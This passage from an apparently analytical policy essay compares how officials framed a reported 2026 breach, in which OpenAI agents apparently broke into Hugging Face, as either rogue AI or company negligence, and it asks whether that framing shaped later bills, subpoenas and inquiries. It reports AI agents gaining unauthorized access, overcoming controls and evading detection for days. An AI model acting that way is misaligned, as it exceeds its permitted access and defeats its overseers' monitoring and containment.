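The official statements rarely use only one framing. This table lists each statement's claims about the AI beside its claims about the company. Hawley's words come from his letter, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*.

| Statement | About the AI | About the company |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Lieu's office, 23 July | A model "went rogue" | Future models may have "insufficient guardrails" |
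| House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 31 July | Models "overcame controls" | OpenAI "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity" |
| Iowa Attorney General, 3 August | A model "gained unauthorized access" | OpenAI "unleashed" it "without reasonable controls or oversight" |
| Rep. Casar's office, 10 August | Possibly "a rogue AI model" acting "in defiance of human commands" | "potential negligence" and "culpability" |
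| Sen. Blumenthal's office, 9 September | A "rogue operation" | A "failure of safeguards and containment" |
| Senator Hawley, early September | "AI models going rogue" | "reckless" |

"Unleashed" combines the two framings, since it suggests a dangerous animal and an owner who let it go. Hawley does something similar in his letter when he asks who is liable "when AI goes rogue". A researcher who searched these texts for "rogue" would classify most of them as hazard framings, but a search for words such as "negligence" and "reckless" would put several of the same texts under instrument framings.

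Nguyen and colleagues warn that "rogue" language can distract investigators from the company. So far, officials have still asked about the company's conduct. The House members who wrote of a possible "rogue AI model" also asked whether anyone had warned OpenAI, whether it had monitored the agents and when it could have stopped them. Blumenthal asked how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages its agents had posted on public websites. One practical reason is that investigators can demand documents from a company but not from a model. The language could still matter if a judge or jury has to decide what OpenAI should have foreseen.

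Official wording also depends on the audience. In a press release, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) accused OpenAI of having "unleashed" its model. In a subpoena, the same office called the incident the "July 2026 Intrusion" (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). A subpoena has to identify which documents a company must produce, and this neutral label does so without implying who was in control. A researcher who coded only press releases would overestimate how much dramatic language enters the legal process.

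### What would have happened anyway

Many of these responses had begun, in some form, before anyone could describe the breach in public.

| Response | Before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July | After it |
|---|---|---|
| A kill switch law | The posted text carries a drafting stamp of 13 July | The sponsors introduced it and cited the breach |
| Compulsory incident reports | Moran had introduced a reporting bill on 25 June | CNAS, Klonick and Branch all called for reporting |
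| A ban on superintelligence | ControlAI was already campaigning for one | It repeated the demand, and members of Congress introduced a ban in September |
| State inquiries | Several states were investigating the safety of ChatGPT's users | More states began to ask about hacking |
| A Senate inquiry | Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed an AI evaluation law in 2025 | Hawley opened an investigation |

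The clearest evidence is the date stamp on the draft Kill Switch Act, which is eight days before OpenAI's disclosure and three days before Hugging Face's first public report of an attack. OpenAI's account of the breach therefore cannot have led to that draft, though it may have affected the bill's publicity.

Lieu gives another reason for the bill. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline because it thought their safeguards were too weak. Lieu considers export controls clumsy because they leave officials no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, and he wants a procedure designed for AI. His explanation weakens Klonick's suggestion that the story of the breach led lawmakers towards a kill switch. A general fear of powerful machines could still have influenced the draft, since it long predates the breach.

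The state inquiries also had a precedent. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had received a subpoena from several states. Attorneys general already had investigative powers and an interest in the company before the breach gave them a new subject. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the FTC's investigation began in the summer, which could mean before or after the breach.

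Officials would probably have responded in some way whether they called the agents rogue, defective or badly supervised. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. A company whose software breaks into another company and goes unnoticed for days can expect questions from the authorities.

People with different accounts of the breach also supported monitoring. CNAS treats it as a warning about uncontrolled AI and Klonick treats it as ordinary corner-cutting, but both want mandatory incident reports and closer outside scrutiny of internal testing. CNAS also wants more alignment research and a much larger budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which receives about $10 million a year, while Klonick wants clear liability. Arguments for liability also come from more than one framing, since Porcaro used the same breach to argue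 that advanced AI is ultrahazardous.

OpenAI's response does not fully match its description of the breach either. According to TechSpot, the company called the breach a "warning shot" but promised stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring, the repairs one would expect if it thought it had built a poor test environment. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it would slow the development of its models, which better fits the description of a warning shot.

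Framing had a clearer effect on the scope of some responses than on whether they happened. Hawley's inquiry covers the existential risk of AI products as well as the breach, and an investigation into a badly configured test would have had little reason to include extinction. But that part of his letter also drew on public warnings by Anthropic researchers that same week. Calls for a ban depend even more on the hazard framing, because a company's carelessness would ordinarily justify supervising its tests rather than banning the technology.

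One politician can also use both framings for different purposes. In August, Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI about negligence, focusing on what the company had done. In September, he sponsored the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which addressed what nobody should build.

### The limits of one case

We cannot know from this record what would have happened if OpenAI had announced on 21 July that it had configured a test badly. Fewer senators might have mentioned extinction, or the facts alone might have alarmed them just as much.

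Other events also make it hard to attribute the later responses to the OpenAI breach. The FTC was investigating incidents at two companies. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force said in October that AI companies must report incidents immediately, but Curi links this to Anthropic's use of government systems. Counting every new rule after July as a result of the breach would overstate its effect.

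The June export controls offer a rough comparison. Kahn and Forlini report that the US government imposed them after Amazon found a way around one Anthropic model's safeguards. The response was an immediate shutdown, although nobody had reported an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The actual break-in in July led mainly to letters, bills and subpoenas. One would expect the opposite if officials simply matched their response to the harm. The powers available to them may explain the difference, since export controls apply more easily to models on the market than to a research prototype that OpenAI had already switched off. But the two cases also differ in the company, the product and the kind of danger, so we cannot isolate any one cause by comparing them.

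The breach is also atypical. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, points out that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than those confined to their own systems. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said related incidents had been happening internally for some time. Incidents that never become public produce no competing descriptions or inquiries, so the cases available for study are those most likely to show a strong response.

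Future amendments to the Kill Switch Act could help show whether framing affects policy. Lawmakers who blame OpenAI's test environment for the breach have a reason to remove the exclusion for structured testing and add containment standards, while those who blame the models' power have more reason to lower the threshold for a shutdown order. If lawmakers' explanations of the breach predict their amendments, even among members who held similar views on regulation before July, that would be stronger evidence than any statement made so far.
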